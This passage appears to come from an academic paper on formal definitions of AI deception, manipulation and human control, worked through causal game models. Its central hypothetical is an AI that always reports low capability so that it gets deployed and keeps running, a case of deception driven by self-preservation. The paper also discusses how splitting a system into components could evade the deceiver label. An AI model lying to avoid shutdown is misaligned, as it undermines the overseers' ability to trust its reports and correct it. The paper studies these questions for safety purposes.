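Now the experimenter announces that a saboteur will break a sound system with probability *q*. The mistaken operator should switch the system off when 0.9(1 − *q*) falls below one half, at *q* = 0.44. The well-informed operator should wait until 2.25 × 0.4(1 − *q*) falls below (0.6 + 0.4*q*)/6, at *q* = 0.83. The value of *q* at which the operator switches the system off therefore seems to show whether she has a false belief or an unusual goal.

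But it does so only if she takes the announcement at face value. A mistaken operator who treated the risk as about 54% of the announced figure would also wait until *q* = 0.83. The experimenter could test how much she trusts announcements, but he would need another assumption to interpret that test. Experiments narrow the possibilities a great deal if we assume people are roughly rational, but they can't replace that assumption.

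Another reply is to use evidence other than choices. Langlois and Everitt use a learning system's training algorithm to work out which structure it optimises. For a human operator, a tester can ask how often she thinks the system fails, but her answer is also behaviour, so the tester has to assume it is sincere.

The ambiguity affects some parts of an attribution more than others. An operator who wanted floods and planned as badly as possible would adapt to the same changes as an ordinary operator, so Kenton and colleagues' procedure would draw the same arrows for both and identify the same decisions and utilities. We can learn quite a lot from behaviour about which variables an agent responds to and cares about, but less about whether she wants more or less of something, or what she believes.

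### An evaluation game with an off switch

We can extend the evaluation game to see how these problems affect the definitions. The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1, and the human's screen only repeats the AI's report, as the auditor discovered. After deploying the AI, the human also receives an accurate log of its capability and can ask it to shut down. Her request cuts the power whether or not the AI cooperates.

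The human's utility is 1 if an honest AI is running at the end, −5 if a dishonest one is, and 0 if none is. The AI's utility is 1 if it is running at the end and −1 if it is not.

The AI and the human are both wrong about the structure of the game. The AI thinks that its report is the only information the human will ever get, and that she wants to deploy it only if its capability is low. It therefore always reports "low". The human knows this, but she is certain that her screen shows the real capability and would expose a false report. She deploys the AI if the report matches the screen. If the log contradicts the screen, she concludes that the log is broken.

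As in the auditor's version, the human expects an average utility of 0.9 and gets 0.4. If she had trusted the log, she would have got 0.9. The AI gets the payoff of 1 that it expects, but it would have got the same by being honest.

Suppose the AI's capability is high but it reports "low". The human deploys it, the log shows "high", and she leaves it running. Does the AI deceive her? Does it have an incentive to influence her decisions? Is she in control?

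### Three approaches to the same game

The modeller could use a single objective game for all three definitions and assume that both agents know it. The human would then know that the screen is useless and the log is accurate. Whatever the AI did, her best policy would be to deploy it every time and shut it down exactly when the log contradicted its report. The AI's best response would be to report honestly, which would earn it 1 on average, compared with 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 for always reporting "low". The modeller would conclude that there is no deception and that the human is in control. The AI would still have an instrumental control incentive on her decisions, but only to keep her trust by telling the truth.

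These answers are consistent with each other, but they describe two agents who know much more than the real ones. The real AI lied, and the human ignored the log. The modeller could insert the agents' actual policies instead of solving the game, but would still miss the AI's intention, because an honest AI would also have earned 1 from this human. Foxabbott and colleagues quote a game theory textbook in which the situations where everyone's beliefs come from a common prior make up "a set of measure zero" among all possible situations. Roughly, this means that beliefs picked at random would almost never fit this approach.

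Alternatively, the modeller could evaluate each agent's beliefs and intentions in that agent's own model, and evaluate truth in the objective model. The AI intends the human to deploy it, because in its model she would reject an honest report of high capability. The human is certain that the AI's capability is low, which is false, and the AI doesn't share this belief. So the AI deceives her.

This approach also implies that she is not in control. Vigilance depends on whether her request is right given her information and the AI's real policy, so it is not a mental term. Her information includes the log. Given what the log shows, leaving the AI running is worth −5 and shutting it down is worth 0, so a vigilant human would ask for shutdown. In her own model, where the log is broken, leaving the AI running is worth 1. If we used that model to define vigilance, anyone confident enough would count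 as in control.

The AI has no incentive to influence the human's decisions in the objective game, because she will leave it running whatever it reports, but it does have one in its own model. The objective game shows whether influencing her would benefit the AI, while the AI's model is a better guide to what it will try.

If manipulation has to be covert, deception can't always be a special case of it, although Carroll and colleagues suggest that it is. The human knows that the AI reports "low" to get her to deploy it, but thinks the report won't influence her. She is aware of the attempt, so in this sense the influence isn't covert, but it still leaves her with a false belief. A definition could avoid this conflict by counting influence as overt only if she also knows whether the attempt is working.

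A modeller who doesn't trust claims about inner models might use only behavioural tests. The test of intention works well here. If an experimenter guarantees that the human will leave the AI running, an AI that lies only when lying helps it will report honestly, so by this test it had intended the human to leave it running. An experimenter who varied the reports would also find that they don't change what the human does, so the AI has no incentive to influence her.

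The test of belief is less helpful, because its result depends on how the human learns the truth. If the screen showed "high" next to a report of "low", she would reject the AI, so by this test she believes its capability is low. If she learned the truth from the log instead, she would trust the screen too firmly to heed the log and would act as before. By the same test, she would have no belief about the AI's capability, so the AI would not deceive her.

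Control is also difficult to judge from behaviour alone, because the definition of vigilance includes the human's utility, which a modeller would then have to infer. If she leaves a dishonest AI running with an accurate log in front of her, a modeller who assumes that she understands the situation will infer that she doesn't mind dishonesty. Someone with that utility has no reason to ask for shutdown, so he will count her as vigilant and in control, even if she actually misunderstood the situation.

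| Approach | Does the AI deceive her? | Does it have an incentive to influence her decisions? | Is she in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared game | No | Yes, by being honest | Yes |
| Separate models | Yes | Not in reality, but it thinks so | No |
| Behaviour only | Depends on how she learns the truth | No | Depends on the goal that the modeller infers |

The three approaches agree when nobody is wrong about the game's structure. Suppose there were no log for the human to consult, as the AI believes, and both agents knew this. The AI would always report "low" and the human would deploy it. On every approach, a high-capability AI would deceive her and would have an incentive to influence her decision. She would still be in control, since leaving the AI running is worth 0.4 on average, given what she can see.

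Using a separate model for each agent gives the most sensible answers when agents are mistaken, but identifying those models from behaviour requires further assumptions. It therefore seems best to treat behavioural tests as evidence about an agent's model, not as definitions of what the agent believes or intends.

### Conditions for a consistent attribution

An attribution that used separate models could still be inconsistent, for example by giving the human one goal when judging deception and another when judging control. It would have to satisfy at least these conditions:

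1. Each agent has the same goal and the same policy in every definition. If the modeller turns a person into a chance node to check control, the fixed rule has to be the policy that she follows as an agent.
2. Each agent's policy makes sense in the model that the modeller attributes to it. The AI's policy does, because it expects honesty to earn less. If a policy doesn't make sense, the modeller has to revise the agent's model or goal, or specify what error it is making.
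3. Each agent would adapt if it learned of a relevant change in a way that it trusted. This keeps the idea of agency that Kenton and colleagues propose without assuming that agents already know the truth.
4. The modeller says whose model counts as objective.
5. The answers do not change when someone merges or splits variables without changing what the model predicts.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction to check that a simpler model still predicts the effects of changes, but when a definition refers to beliefs, a merger of variables also has to be valid in every agent's subjective model. In the extended game, the screen always shows what the AI reported, so a modeller might merge the screen and the report into one variable. As long as nobody tampers with the screen, the merged model correctly predicts the human's decisions and both payoffs.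 But the human mistakenly thinks that the screen can expose a false report, and the merged model can't represent this belief because it has only one variable for both.

An AI can count as a deceiver when its decision is modelled as one variable but not when that variable is split. Suppose the AI has two components, like the actor-critic system. A scorer predicts how likely the human is to leave the AI running after each possible report, and a writer sends the report with the highest score. The writer's utility is the score, and the scorer's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Neither component intends to influence the human, so neither deceives her in the two-agent model, but the AI does deceive her in a model with a single agent whose goal is to keep running. If the scorer's predictions match what the single agent would expect, both models predict the same reports.

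A consistent attribution needs a rule for such cases. One option is to count a system as deceiving someone if any valid simplified model of it contains a deceiver. This would stop designers from avoiding the label by dividing a system into parts that each have an innocent goal. It could also count too many systems as deceptive, because a modeller who searched through enough simplified models might find a deceiver in a group of largely unrelated agents. The rule would exclude many of these cases if it required the simplified model to predict how the whole group adapts when its circumstances change.
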